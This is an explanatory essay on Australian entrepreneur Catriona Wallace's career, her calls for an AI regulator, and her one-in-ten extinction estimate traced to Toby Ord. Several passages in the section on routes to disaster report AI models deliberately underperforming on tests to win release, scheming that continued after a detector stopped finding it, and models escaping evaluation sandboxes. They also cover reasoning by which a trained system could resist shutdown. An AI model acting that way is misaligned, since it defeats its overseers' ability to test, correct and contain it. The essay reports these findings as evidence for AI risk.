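# Catriona Wallace's warnings about AI and her calls for regulation

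## Who Catriona Wallace is and how she came to favour regulation

Catriona Wallace is an Australian technology entrepreneur, author and speaker. She founded a company that sold AI chatbots to financial firms, chairs a fund that invests in AI companies, and in 2023 became an investor on the television programme *Shark Tank Australia*. Since then she has told general audiences that AI is the greatest existential risk humanity faces, and that Australia should have an AI safety regulator. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, which includes futures where people survive in permanently bleak conditions.

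Her earlier work was in responsible AI, a less dramatic field concerned with building and using AI under principles such as fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. People in that field agree on the principles more readily than on how to make companies follow them. A company can drop a voluntary code when it becomes inconvenient, but faces penalties if it breaks binding regulation. In 2019 Wallace mainly emphasised companies governing themselves, but by early 2023 she wanted legislation for at least one technology.

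### Flamingo AI

Wallace joined the New South Wales police at nineteen and stayed about four years. She told The Brilliant in 2021 that the force had struck her as "pretty dysfunctional", and that she had wondered whether technology could improve it. She took that question to university, and in 2007 finished a doctorate in organisational behaviour on when computers would replace, enhance or detract from a human leader's effect. She knows at first hand how companies buy and use AI, but has to rely on other people's research on how an advanced system might escape human control.

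After two research and consulting firms, Wallace founded Flamingo AI. She gives the founding year as 2013 in Qantas' *How Dr Catriona Wallace Is Pushing Australia in the Right Direction*, a 2023 career interview, and as 2014 in Speakers Corner's *Do We Have Unconscious Bias in AI?*. The product reached the market in mid-2014, with National Australia Bank as its pilot customer. It helped people buy complicated financial products online. A customer followed a link, worked through the options with an employee or an automated assistant, got a quote and paid. The software analysed every question, keystroke and chat message and learned from them. Cre8tek, which was buying the company, told investors in *Agreement to Acquire Software Company Flamingo Customer Experience Inc* (2016) that employees would therefore be "required less or even not at all". The product roughly applied the idea in Wallace's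 thesis to sales staff instead of leaders.

Cre8tek, a small company already listed on the Australian Securities Exchange (ASX), bought Flamingo in a back-door listing, in which a private business joins the exchange by being taken over by a listed one. Cre8tek expected Wallace to hold about 22.5 per cent of the votes once the deal closed, before it raised new capital. Its shares resumed trading on 17 November 2016, according to ASX's *Cre8tek Limited* (2016). Wallace has said that the company, with women as chief executive and chair, was only the second women-led business to list on the exchange.

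*Last dance for Flamingo AI with all assets to be sold*, in Business News Australia, contrasts the company's "fire sale" of May 2020 with its position in late 2017, when, by then renamed Flamingo AI, it had a market value of around $96 million on half-yearly revenue of $242,385. Flamingo had concluded that it was unlikely to raise the money it needed to serve its clients, and it first agreed to sell for a nominal $100, as Insurance News reported. That deal fell through, and later in 2020 BDNM Investments agreed to pay $500,000 for the two operating subsidiaries, whose staff, according to The Market Online, had already left. Wallace's explanation, in the Qantas interview, is that the pandemic cut her off from the American business and that Google and Amazon had begun giving away "exactly the same product". She says she coaches founders on the failure.

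### Leaving it to companies, 2019 to 2021

While Flamingo was still trading, the Australian government was drafting its first AI ethics framework, and Wallace advised the responsible minister, Karen Andrews, without pay. The principles out for consultation included fairness, transparency, privacy and contestability, meaning a person's ability to challenge a machine's decision. Wallace thought they made sense. But in a July interview, Westpac's *Ethics, diversity key as AI takes hold* (2019), she urged organisations to develop their own frameworks without waiting for the government's. The technology, she said, was "far faster than the law or the regulations". Nobody had settled whether a law would govern the code or the algorithms, so responsibility fell to the companies using AI and the vendors selling it.

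At the time, she worried about discrimination and jobs. She said that men, typically young men, did 90 per cent of the coding, and that people who train a system can pass on their own biases without noticing. She cited predictions that women and minority groups would hold 90 per cent of the jobs due for automation. She thought call centres were especially exposed.

She spoke in stronger terms the same year at CeBIT, a technology conference in Sydney. According to Brard (2021), in *Flamingo Ai Founder Dr Catriona Wallace On AI And The Future*, she told the audience that the world had three major problems: climate change, nuclear war and disruptive technologies. As Brard explains it, the third meant the unfinished work on ethics, human rights and bias in code, not the extinction she later warned about. She also raised the "singularity", a point at which AI would outdo people at work, programming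 and thinking, and which some specialists put as little as fifteen years off. The phrase that AI "must be controlled" is Brard's. He quotes Wallace asking for "great ethical leadership", but not for a law.

By February 2020 she sounded less patient. Flamingo had joined a pilot of the government's new voluntary ethics principles, and Wallace appeared on a panel that Gillezeau covered for the *Australian Financial Review* in *Why Australia is falling behind on artificial intelligence*. Wallace called the guidelines an important step but said they "don't have any teeth yet". She complained that no explicit law set out "a clear legal path" for her as a vendor or for her clients. Without one, she expected more data breaches over the next twelve months and more systems that treated customers unfairly.

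By the time of the 2021 profile in The Brilliant, Wallace had less faith in the industry's ability to govern itself. She said she had repeatedly met people buying or building AI who did not understand its ethics, which she blamed more on ignorance than bad intent. In 2020 she had started a consultancy, Ethical AI Advisory, to teach them. She was gloomier about the largest technology companies, whose business models were harder to fix by teaching. Google had just ousted Timnit Gebru, a leader of its ethical AI team, after a study critical of the company's kind of language model, and Wallace took this as a sign of where the industry stood. The firms profited from steering what people buy and how they vote, and she said their business models were "not properly aligned with ethics", though she added that this did not make the firms themselves unethical.

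### *Checkmate Humanity*

In August 2022 Wallace and several colleagues published *Checkmate Humanity: The how and why of responsible AI*. The Book Adviser's *Checkmate Humanity* lists her co-authors as Sam Kirshner and Richard Vidgen, with Tiberio Caetano, Rumtin Sepasspour and Kimberlee Weatherall. Kirshner is an associate professor of business analytics at the University of New South Wales, according to Smith School of Business' *Sam Kirshner*. Weatherall is a legal scholar, Sepasspour specialises in policy on catastrophic risks, and Caetano is a machine-learning researcher at the Gradient Institute, a non-profit that works on ethics and accountability in AI systems. The publisher's description on Bookwire lists nine contributors, including "an entrepreneur", who must be Wallace.

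The book centres on a classification of the harms AI can do, which the authors call the world's first. It orders them by scale, from injury to one person up to existential risk. Two earlier examples linked to Wallace illustrate the lower end. The 2020 panel included the example of a loan system that treats men and women differently. Brard's account of the CeBIT talk describes a health app that recognised heart attacks in middle-aged men but labelled the same symptoms in women as panic attacks. Such systems can deny one applicant a loan or leave one patient untreated, and the harm grows as more organisations hand more of their decisions to them.

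That last step is the book's explanation of why harm happens. According to the publisher's summary, AI "by itself can do nothing" and gains agency when an organisation builds it into its decisions. The resulting harm can be deliberate or unintended, and much of it goes unnoticed because people often do not know that AI is involved. The book examines how companies develop and deploy AI, proposes an index for measuring how responsibly they do it, and closes with a chapter on regulation to limit harm and repair it afterwards.

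This is a persuasive account of loans and diagnoses, and it identifies the people a law would have to bind. It is less persuasive about extinction, at the top of the scale. The usual worry there is unaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and that people may be unable to correct. Such a system would do much by itself. Placing biased lending and human extinction on one scale helps show that somebody is responsible for both, but it can also suggest that extinction is just a more severe form of the same problem, and that evidence for one risk is evidence for the other. A regulator would learn little from audits that catch a biased loan model about whether people could still switch off a far more capable machine.

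### The metaverse and the lesson of social media

By the time the book appeared, Wallace had moved on to another technology, the metaverse. The term has no settled definition, but the Responsible Metaverse Alliance's *About Us* describes it as immersive technologies through which people meet in three-dimensional virtual worlds, usually with a headset. Wallace founded the Alliance, a social enterprise, and launched it in July 2022 to help politicians and regulators deal with the harms of those worlds before most people had entered them.

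She explained the move in *Checkmate humanity*, a podcast interview that the consulting firm Protiviti published in February 2023. She said that as a start-up founder she would not have wanted regulation, but "now, I've learned it's absolutely imperative that this new world is regulated." She was talking about the metaverse, so it is a stretch to quote the sentence as her verdict on AI in general, though in the same conversation she called AI one of the metaverse's core technologies.

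Her memory of herself is also a bit too simple. In February 2020, while still an executive director of Flamingo, she was already complaining that the company had no law to follow. She may have been thinking of its first years. Either way, her views changed gradually, starting before she sold.

Wallace favours regulation because of what happened with social media. She dates that era from 2004 and holds that the law was "way behind" throughout, while the platforms brought real benefits but also a great deal of harm, particularly to women, children and the vulnerable. She estimates that governments tend to run about five years behind technology companies, and in early 2023 she expected the metaverse to be a predominant way of working and living within three to five years. On those estimates, a government that waits for the metaverse to arrive will be writing rules for virtual worlds already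 full of people. She also pointed to specific harms. The Christchurch killer had livestreamed his massacre over social media, and Australian police had told her of offenders who used avatars to groom children into sexual acts, recorded them and then extorted money.

In 2019 Wallace concluded that because law was slow, companies should lead. By 2023 she still thought law was slow, but she had stopped expecting the largest companies to lead. Slow law does little damage if companies restrain themselves, and without that expectation she concluded that legislators should start sooner. She told Protiviti that the largest companies' business models "do not have ethics in them", a harder line than she had taken two years before.

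This is a respectable argument, partly because it doesn't depend on a forecast about superhuman machines, but it does require somebody to pick the right technology in advance. Brard, writing up the CeBIT talk, sided with the blogger Tim Urban, who had said that we cannot regulate technology we cannot predict. Wallace's record gives Urban some support. She decided to switch "out of AI into metaverse" when Mark Zuckerberg renamed Facebook as Meta, in October 2021. ChatGPT came out thirteen months later. The three-year mark of her three-to-five-year window passed in early 2026, and generative AI has taken the place in daily life that she had foreseen for virtual worlds. A parliament that shared her priorities in 2022 might well have legislated for headsets first. Her best reply would be that the duties she has in mind, such as keeping children safe, need not mention any particular device.

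Social media did its damage over years, and legislators could still act afterwards, however late. If AI poses a real risk of extinction, the case for early rules is stronger than the one Wallace made in the podcast, because legislators could not act after the harm was done. The history of social media is not evidence either way about whether that risk is real.

### Her commercial interests

Wallace makes her living partly from AI. Since 2020 she has chaired Boab AI, which SXSW Sydney's *Catriona Wallace* describes as the AI accelerator and venture fund of Artesian Capital, an investment firm. Boab AI initially planned to back 32 young companies over four years and to raise $100 million for 150 more. Wallace became a familiar face from 2023 through *Shark Tank*, where entrepreneurs pitch to a panel of investors. She first refused to join the panel, then accepted on condition that she could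 talk about ethics and the environment. She is also a paid speaker, with a fee range of $10,001 to $20,000 listed in Speakers Inc's *Dr. Catriona Wallace*. A more recent biography, Saxton's *Catriona Wallace*, calls her a former Shark and promotes a newer book, *Rapid Transformation*, on leadership, ritual and AI.

These interests conflict. Strict rules would cost the companies Boab invests in, so when Wallace calls for regulation she is to some extent arguing against her own fund. But clear law can help a small vendor, because cautious customers buy less readily when they don't know what is legal, as Wallace complained in 2020. A speaker on the dangers of AI also does better when audiences find the subject alarming, and Wallace says the technology giants she criticises undercut her company. These interests don't make her arguments false, but they are a reason to trace her figures to their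 origin before relying on them.

Her description of herself as "an independent voice" is also somewhat overstated. She told Qantas that she could speak freely because she had no ties to government, a corporation or a particular charity. Yet her Alliance had worked with the Gradient Institute, of which she was a director, on the New South Wales government's metaverse strategy, and Boab was set up in partnership with LaunchVic, the Victorian government's start-up agency. In the Qantas interview she also warned chief executives that they would be at "a serious disadvantage" if they did not adopt AI now. She sees no conflict between urging companies to adopt AI and urging governments to restrain it, and for ordinary business software there may be none. Her advice to companies is harder to reconcile with the one-in-ten chance of AI destroying humanity that she has cited to general audiences.

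## Her claim that AI could destroy humanity

In 2023, while *Shark Tank Australia* was on air, an interviewer from the lifestyle website The Latch asked Wallace, half joking, whether people would one day look back on AI as they do on the nuclear bomb. Wallace answered seriously that, according to the literature on existential risk, AI was the number one danger, ahead of nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. She put the chance of AI destroying humanity this century at one in ten, compared with one in 30 for a pandemic and one in a thousand for climate change. In the same interview, she called AI "hugely beneficial" and told workers to press their bosses for more of it.

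Wallace repeated the number two years later, in an October 2025 interview for Women Love Tech, saying that humanity has "a one-in-ten chance of being wiped out by AI" before 2100 (Foyster, 2025, *Dr. Catriona Wallace on AI's Existential Risks*). Foyster adds that Wallace was referring to research from Oxford University.

Her publicity is milder than her interviews, in which she rates AI as three times as dangerous as a pandemic. The blurb for one of her talks on the website of Keynote Entertainment, a speakers' agency, describes AI as an existential risk "on par with nuclear war and pandemics". In May 2023, many AI scientists and executives signed a similar statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside those two dangers. An agency may have written the blurb, so the interviews are better evidence of what she thinks.

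### Where the figures come from

Wallace named no author in either interview, but her numbers almost certainly come from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who published *The Precipice* in 2020. She mentioned Oxford, and three of her figures match his. Ord repeated his best guesses for the next 100 years in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*: one in 10 for unaligned AI, one in 30 for pandemics, and one in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war.

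Wallace repeated Ord's numbers correctly but changed what they measure. Ord was estimating the chance of any existential catastrophe, not only extinction. She told The Latch that existential risks could also "severely limit humanity's potential", but by 2025 she was saying "wiped out". Ord's chance of everybody dying has to be lower than one in ten, but his table doesn't show how much lower.

The pandemic figure has a similar problem, because Ord's one in 30 is for engineered pandemics. He puts natural ones at about one in 10,000, as the blog post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020) points out. People who had just lived through Covid would probably take "a pandemic" to mean another Covid, which Ord says was not an existential risk.

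Wallace also shortened the period, ending it in 2100 rather than about 2120, when Ord's hundred years end. This is the least important of her changes, because the years after 2100 may add very little risk if AI able to outperform people at almost every task arrives by 2050. Ord's book started from a roughly one-in-two chance that such AI would arrive within the century, and most of the danger starts when it does. He therefore does not assume that the risk is spread evenly. If it were, a 10 per cent risk over a century would become about 7.8 per cent over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 (1 − 0.9^0.77).

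Ord's overall figure of one in ten also depends on his starting point. If nearly all the risk comes from AI of that kind, one in ten overall means about one in five if somebody builds it. Anyone who accepts the rest of Ord's reasoning but now thinks such AI is almost certain to arrive this century should therefore put the risk closer to one in five. Ord has not made that revision. In 2024 he said that his figures were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had moved far.

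### Four routes to disaster

"We're not going to see a killer robot," Wallace told The Latch. She expected what she calls the multiplier effect, in which AI makes other dangers worse, such as nuclear war and climate change. She also described bad actors using AI to shut down power and transport or bring down the financial system, and thought it "entirely possible" that machines would develop enough awareness to take over from their human masters. Foyster's 2025 list, which is not in Wallace's own words, has four threats: multiplier effects, bad actors, agency (AI making decisions on its own) and accidental AI (the unintended consequences of misaligned technology). Foyster describes the multiplier effect as AI amplifying misinformation, bias and conflict, a much milder danger than nuclear war.

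Ord's one-in-ten estimate may not cover all the dangers Wallace lists. He mainly has in mind an AI system seizing control of the future, though he mentions deliberate misuse as another threat. MichaelA lists five things "unaligned AI" might include, from systems that ignore their operators' wishes to systems that faithfully obey a malicious operator, and can't tell which of them Ord counted. If Ord left out malicious use, his estimate excludes Wallace's bad actors. The total risk from her list would then be higher than one in ten, and she would have been understating it.

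The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) supports the idea of a multiplier effect, saying that AI "changes the speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist". How much extinction risk this adds depends on which danger AI multiplies. On Wallace's figures, the risk from climate change is one in 1,000, so even a tenfold increase would raise it only to one in 100. The risk from a pandemic starts at one in 30, so AI would only have to triple it to reach one in ten. AI could plausibly do this by giving someone with undergraduate biology the abilities of a professor. Very few people want to release a catastrophic virus, but more of them would then be able to. Pandemics are Wallace's best example of the multiplier effect, but she didn't mention them in her answer to The Latch.

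Her examples involving bad actors are weaker. A long failure of power, transport and banking would kill a great many people, but the survivors could rebuild, so it would not normally count as existential. Seyedali Mirjalili, an AI professor at Torrens University Australia, gives a stronger example. He thinks people using AI are more likely to destroy civilisation than AI acting alone, most clearly through military use and pervasive surveillance. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe without killing everyone.

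Wallace's warning about machines taking over depends on their becoming aware, so sceptics can easily reply that computers aren't conscious. Ord explains in the November 2025 podcast interview *#131 Toby Ord* why machines could pose this danger without being conscious. Developers train many systems by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. A robot rewarded for delivering pizza learns to avoid holes, because falling into one would stop the delivery. A more capable system could work out that arrest or damage would also stop the delivery, and that money and influence help with nearly any goal. It would then have reasons to resist people even if it felt nothing.

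Accidents start with the system's goal. Training can instil the wrong one. For example, researchers have found image-recognition systems that identify objects partly by the background of the photograph. A system can also learn exactly the goal its makers specified when they left out something important, such as telling a factory to make as many paperclips as possible without telling it when to stop. Agency and accident are therefore mostly the same risk, because the mistake is in the goal and the system's ability to act makes that mistake dangerous.

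Some of this behaviour has already appeared in tests. Ord describes tests of OpenAI's o3 model by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems. The model reasoned that it was probably being assessed, and in some cases it deliberately did badly because it had read that a high score would prevent its release. When OpenAI tried to train such scheming out of a system, its detector stopped finding any, but the scheming continued. None of these systems could have taken over anything, but the experiments show that a system can learn to pass a safety test without becoming safe.

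### How far to trust one in ten

Wallace's warning does not depend on the one-in-ten figure. Ord argued in his book that a sceptic who preferred one in 100 should still treat the danger as a global priority, and it is hard to disagree when the loss would be permanent. The warning does depend on a reason to think that control could fail, and the companies' own staff now supply one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI, wrote in a personal capacity in September 2026 that researchers cannot yet align these systems dependably and have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He also said that developers carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. If systems keep getting more capable under these conditions,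 somebody will eventually build one that people can't correct.

The number itself is much less certain. Ord told readers not to treat his estimates as objective or precise, and said each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". That puts AI at about 3 to 30 per cent and engineered pandemics at about 1 to 10 per cent. Because the two ranges overlap, Wallace can't safely rank AI above pandemics on Ord's evidence, though AI's range is still well above those for climate change and nuclear war. MichaelA thinks even a factor of three is too narrow a margin, and that a researcher might still not know the right order of magnitude after a decade of study.

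Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, reaches a much lower estimate by breaking the danger into steps. He gives even odds that AI will surpass people within the century. He then gives a one-in-ten chance to each of three further steps: that it can gain power over humanity, that it has a reason to, and that it either causes extinction or keeps its power permanently. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.1 three times gives 0.0005, or one in 2,000, 200 times lower than Ord's figure. Fodor's main reason is that intelligence alone does not bring power. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan were not the greatest minds of their generations, but they won people's loyalty and took over existing institutions. He doubts that a machine without a body could do the same.

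This lays out the disagreement usefully but doesn't settle it. If the three one-in-ten steps were one in two, the answer would be about 6 per cent, not far from Ord's. Nobody has measured any of the steps, and Fodor asks readers not to take the numbers very seriously. Some of the reasoning is also out of date. Fodor thought deep learning, the method behind today's AI, generalised poorly beyond the task it was trained for, but language models have since shown otherwise. Fodor's doubt about motive held up longer. In 2024 Ord accepted that language models are not inherently agents, so the takeover scenario in his book did not directly apply to them. By late 2025 he thought further reinforcement learning had made them more like agents again.

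Another criticism is that ranking a long list of dangers by very uncertain estimates tends to put an overestimate at the top, because large errors push entries upwards. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. The blog post *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) simulated the effect and found that the estimate for the top threat was typically more than 50,000 times too high. Under less extreme assumptions, it was still typically more than 100 times too high. The result depends heavily on how wrong the modeller assumes people to be, and titotal says the article is not rigorous science. People can also judge the risk from AI by examining the arguments and testing the systems, rather than relying only on its place in a list. The optimizer's curse is still a good reason for Wallace to be careful with the phrase "number one".

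Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, told CNN that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess," according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Hinton's own guess is 10 to 20 per cent. His remark applies equally to reassuring guesses, such as AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

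*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments have to choose among speculative dangers, and that they don't worry much about alien invasion. The comparison is poor, because people are spending billions of dollars to develop AI and nobody is trying to bring aliens here. But the essay's criticism of unreliable probabilities does apply to how Wallace presented the one in ten figure. She introduced it to The Latch with the words "if we look at the statistics on that". No such statistics exist, and the figure is one philosopher's careful judgement, which he asked people not to read as a measurement.

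The Conversation asked five Australian researchers whether AI endangers humanity's existence, and three said no. Aaron Snoswell, of Queensland University of Technology, disagreed with Shafiabady, who said yes. He called current systems "stochastic parrots", sophisticated pattern-matchers whose progress was incremental and unsustainable. Simon Coghlan, of the University of Melbourne, saw little evidence that a devastating superintelligence was coming soon. These objections rest on the technology's limits, and recent progress has weakened them. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, counts OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, among the year's breakthroughs. That result is hard to reconcile with Snoswell's description.

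Coghlan also worried that talk of superintelligence distracts from biased decisions and lost jobs. That can happen, but the criticism doesn't fit Wallace well, because she spent years on those subjects before she warned about superintelligence. The third sceptic, Sarah Vivienne Bentley of the national science agency CSIRO, argued that people write, fund and regulate AI, so any threat comes from people. *Checkmate Humanity* makes much the same argument. It is sound about who is responsible, but people can still fail to control the systems they design.

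### What experts estimate now

In his 2020 book, Ord called AI the most speculative of the major risks. Asked about that in *#131 Toby Ord*, he said it was "certainly less speculative now", though progress might stall or alignment might be easier than people feared. He described four scenarios: AI systems take power, people use AI to take power, someone uses AI's advice to build a weapon that causes extinction, or humanity loses control gradually. In the last scenario, AI systems compete with people for money until they hold most of the wealth and then most of the power. He doesn't know which scenario is the most dangerous. Wallace's list has no clear place for gradual loss of control, which involves neither an attack nor an accident.

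Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risk of human extinction from AI, and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the surge in public attention to the subject that followed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". According to Nolan, he added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Wallace gives a similar probability, but over the rest of the century, so Hubinger's warning is far more urgent than hers.

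Hubinger considers the risk from current models low but worries about later ones that can improve themselves, a qualification that The State of AI says most headlines left out. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by an international group of experts, similarly found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. These findings are reassuring about this year, but Wallace's claim covers the period to 2100. The margin of safety also looks smaller after an episode in which, as Marks put it, models from several developers "hacked their way out of secure evaluation environments" and into real companies, though nobody had asked them to.

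Critics suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that suits them. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) responds that its reporters had talked to dozens of insiders over several months and found them increasingly frightened. Coxon also gave up a job to warn of the danger, which makes a marketing motive less likely. Lambert offers a more convincing explanation, that the most extreme views spread furthest because fear is a simple story. Wallace's one-in-ten figure probably appeals to people partly for the same reason.

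Higher numbers are now easy to find. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" at about 50 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects several others, including one from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The estimates cover different events and different periods:

| Who | Estimate | What would happen | By when |
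|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 2023 and 2025 | 10% | AI destroys humanity | 2100 |
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Within 100 years |
| Fodor, 2020 | 0.05% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Within 100 years |
| Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | No date given |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | No date given |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
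| Irving, 2026 | About 50% | Everyone dies | No date given |

Wallace's figure doesn't look extreme beside these others, but they come mostly from people who became known for their views on the subject. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed a broader group of machine-learning researchers. Nolan reports that the typical answer was a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when the question was specifically about disaster through losing control of advanced AI. A specific kind of disaster can't be more likely than disaster in general, so the answers must have depended partly on how the question was worded.

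## What she asks of governments, companies and leaders

### The 2023 consultation

On 1 June 2023, two days after AI scientists and executives released their statement on extinction, the Australian government asked the public how it should govern AI. The discussion paper for its Safe and Responsible AI consultation contained 20 questions. According to Cornwalls' *Mind the Gap* (2023), the paper aimed to identify gaps in existing governance and further measures to support "the development and adoption of AI". Australians had been slow to adopt AI, as Sidley's *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023) notes, and the government hoped better governance would win their trust. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2023) invited views on voluntary approaches, such as tools and principles, and on enforceable ones, such as laws and mandatory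 standards. It later extended the deadline from 26 July to 4 August.

The government was more worried about other AI risks than about extinction. The day after the launch, UTS (2023) identified misinformation as a key issue in the paper and noted that Ed Husic, the industry and science minister, was particularly concerned to protect news. On launch day, a breakfast television presenter read Husic the extinction statement and asked what regulation Australia needed. In the transcript, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Interview with David Koch, Sunrise, Seven Network*, Husic talks about updating existing laws and gives Robodebt as the example of what can go wrong. Robodebt was a government scheme that automatically demanded money from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. It averaged people's yearly income, which is arithmetic and hardly AI. A law on automated decisions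 might have prevented Robodebt, but it would do little about a machine that people can't switch off.

Later that month Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI and a signatory of the statement, visited Australia. Husic said afterwards, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Interview with Kirsten Aiken, ABC's The Business*, that he had tried to "not be an evangelist and not catastrophise". The opposition Coalition was no more pessimistic. In *AI Likely to Have Profound Consequences for Australia* (2023), it welcomed the government's papers and stressed the technology's "very substantial benefits".

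People who took the risk of extinction from AI seriously were exasperated. In July, Australians for AI Safety published an open letter to Husic, which Mulheron (2023) covered on national radio on the 21st. *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023) lists the letter's four requests: recognise catastrophic and existential risks, address them alongside better-known risks, work with other countries on governance, and support safety research. The group's press release, *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, accuses Husic of dismissing such warnings as "darkly negative" and quotes a supporter disappointed that a 42-page paper could leave out "the main thing people are talking about". Husic did have some academics on his side. Information Age's *Does AI pose the same threat as nuclear war* reported that several researchers and ethicists considered the extinction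 statement hype that ignored the technology's real dangers.

A search found no submission from Wallace or the Responsible Metaverse Alliance. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses* gives a total of 510 submissions and 448 published, so one from her or the Alliance could be among the 62 that stayed private. There is also no evidence that she signed the July letter, though the press release names only one signatory, Richard Dazeley of Deakin University. She may have used other channels. She told Qantas that her habit was to "go straight to the top" and raise matters with ministers and commissioners in person, and in another interview that year she described Husic, with whom she worked, as "not bad".

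### A regulator within three years

Wallace told The Latch that she had been "calling publicly along with some other leaders" for an AI safety regulator in Australia within the next two to three years. The article is undated, but it describes *Shark Tank* as already on air, and Paramount ANZ's *Our Sharks Are Looking For The Next Big Aussie Thing* (2023) gives the premiere as 29 August. The article therefore came out more than three weeks after the consultation closed, although Wallace may have given the interview earlier. Her timetable meant a regulator between late 2025 and late 2026.

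Her reasons were the danger of AI, which she had just put at one in ten, and Australia's dependence on foreign technology. She said most AI came from Silicon Valley and Australia could become a "backwater country" where American entrepreneurs went to make money. Australia invested a tenth as much in AI per head as the United States, and she wanted business and government to spend more.

Although low investment is a reason to spend money, it is a poor reason to set up a regulator, because regulators don't fund laboratories and a strict one might put some investors off. The government's theory that rules build trust, and that trust brings adoption, would link regulation to investment, but Wallace didn't mention it.

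Australia's dependence on foreign companies is a better reason for regulation than she made it sound. Australians have little say in how an American company builds its systems, so most of their control comes from setting the terms on which it may sell them in Australia. Husic had asked Altman to let Australian scientists study OpenAI's models, particularly before new releases, and Altman had agreed. A regulator could require that access as a condition of sale.

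The same dependence limits what an Australian regulator could do about extinction. It could keep a dangerous model out of Australian offices, but it couldn't stop a company in California from training one. If that system escaped its makers' control, refusing to buy it would not protect Australians. The July letter addressed this problem better because it called for international governance and safety research. A national regulator would be a small part of the answer to a danger of the size Wallace describes, but it would still be useful. Its inspectors would help Australia work out what to ask for in negotiations, and Australia could show other countries a rule that works.

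She also didn't tell The Latch what powers the regulator would have, what penalties it could impose or which systems it would cover. Scope is the most serious omission, because Wallace counts satellite navigation, Netflix recommendations and timetabling as AI, and estimates that people use it about 35 times a day. A body responsible for all of that would have little time for the few companies whose systems might one day escape control. To regulate those companies, it would need to see models before release, demand test results and order systems withdrawn. Dealing with biased lending would also require loan records and the power to fine banks, along with different staff and probably different laws.

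Her Alliance had been much more precise about virtual worlds. The Responsible Metaverse Alliance's *RMA Metaverse Policy Think Tank Paper Summary* (2022) lists six measures, including bans on profiling people's behaviour or emotions and on immersive advertising to children. Standards Australia's *Metaverse risks & consumer safety requirements highlighted in new whitepaper* (2023) summarises a more detailed white paper written with the Alliance, which proposed, for example, a right not to have software read one's "micro-expressions", signs of emotion too brief for a human to notice. Someone drafting a bill could start from either list, but the Latch interview would give them only the name of an agency and a deadline.

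### How unregulated AI really was

Wallace also told The Latch that, outside Chile, there were "no real laws specifically written that control AI". This was wrong. China had regulated recommendation algorithms since March 2022 and deepfakes since January 2023, and its rules for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023, two weeks before *Shark Tank* returned. In July, New York City had begun enforcing Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year.

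Chile is a strange exception for Wallace to choose. It amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity from new technologies, which may be what she had in mind, but its congress was still considering an AI bill in 2023. She could accurately have said that no country yet had a broad law covering most uses of AI. The European Union was the closest, but its act was still a draft.

She had made the claim even more sweepingly in *Global AI Expert Dr Catriona Wallace*, an interview with the marketing trade magazine B&T. "The main problem with AI is that it is unregulated," she said, adding that there were "no laws or governance, internationally" for developing or deploying it. The interview is undated, but it was online by about 19 May 2023, when the same page carried news that the broadcaster Stan Grant was leaving his ABC programme. She was therefore speaking before the consultation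 opened, when Australia had only voluntary principles written specifically for AI.

Even then, some existing laws applied to AI. A bank that refuses a woman a loan because of her sex breaks discrimination law, whether a clerk or an algorithm makes the decision. Wallace partly conceded this to The Latch, saying that AI might "loosely fit in" under the rules of the human rights and online safety commissioners. But the law had not settled who is responsible when an AI system goes wrong. UTS gave the example of a program that falsely reports that someone has been in prison. In a milder case, ChatGPT wrote a biography of Wallace that credited her with a book that doesn't exist. She laughed about it, but worried about similar mistakes in military systems, credit and health care.

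Parliament can close many of those gaps by amending existing laws, as Husic proposed, without creating a new agency. The risk of extinction is different, because no general law in Australia required developers to show, before releasing a system, that they could still control it or shut it down. Wallace was therefore close to right that AI was unregulated when it came to the danger that worries her most.

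B&T also asked her whether lawmakers can write sensible rules for a technology that keeps changing. "I don't think governments know enough," she replied, and pointed out that few politicians or company directors are technologists. This lack of expertise is a better argument for a regulator than either of the two she gave The Latch. Parliaments routinely hand technical subjects such as medicines and aircraft to specialist bodies because their members can't judge them.

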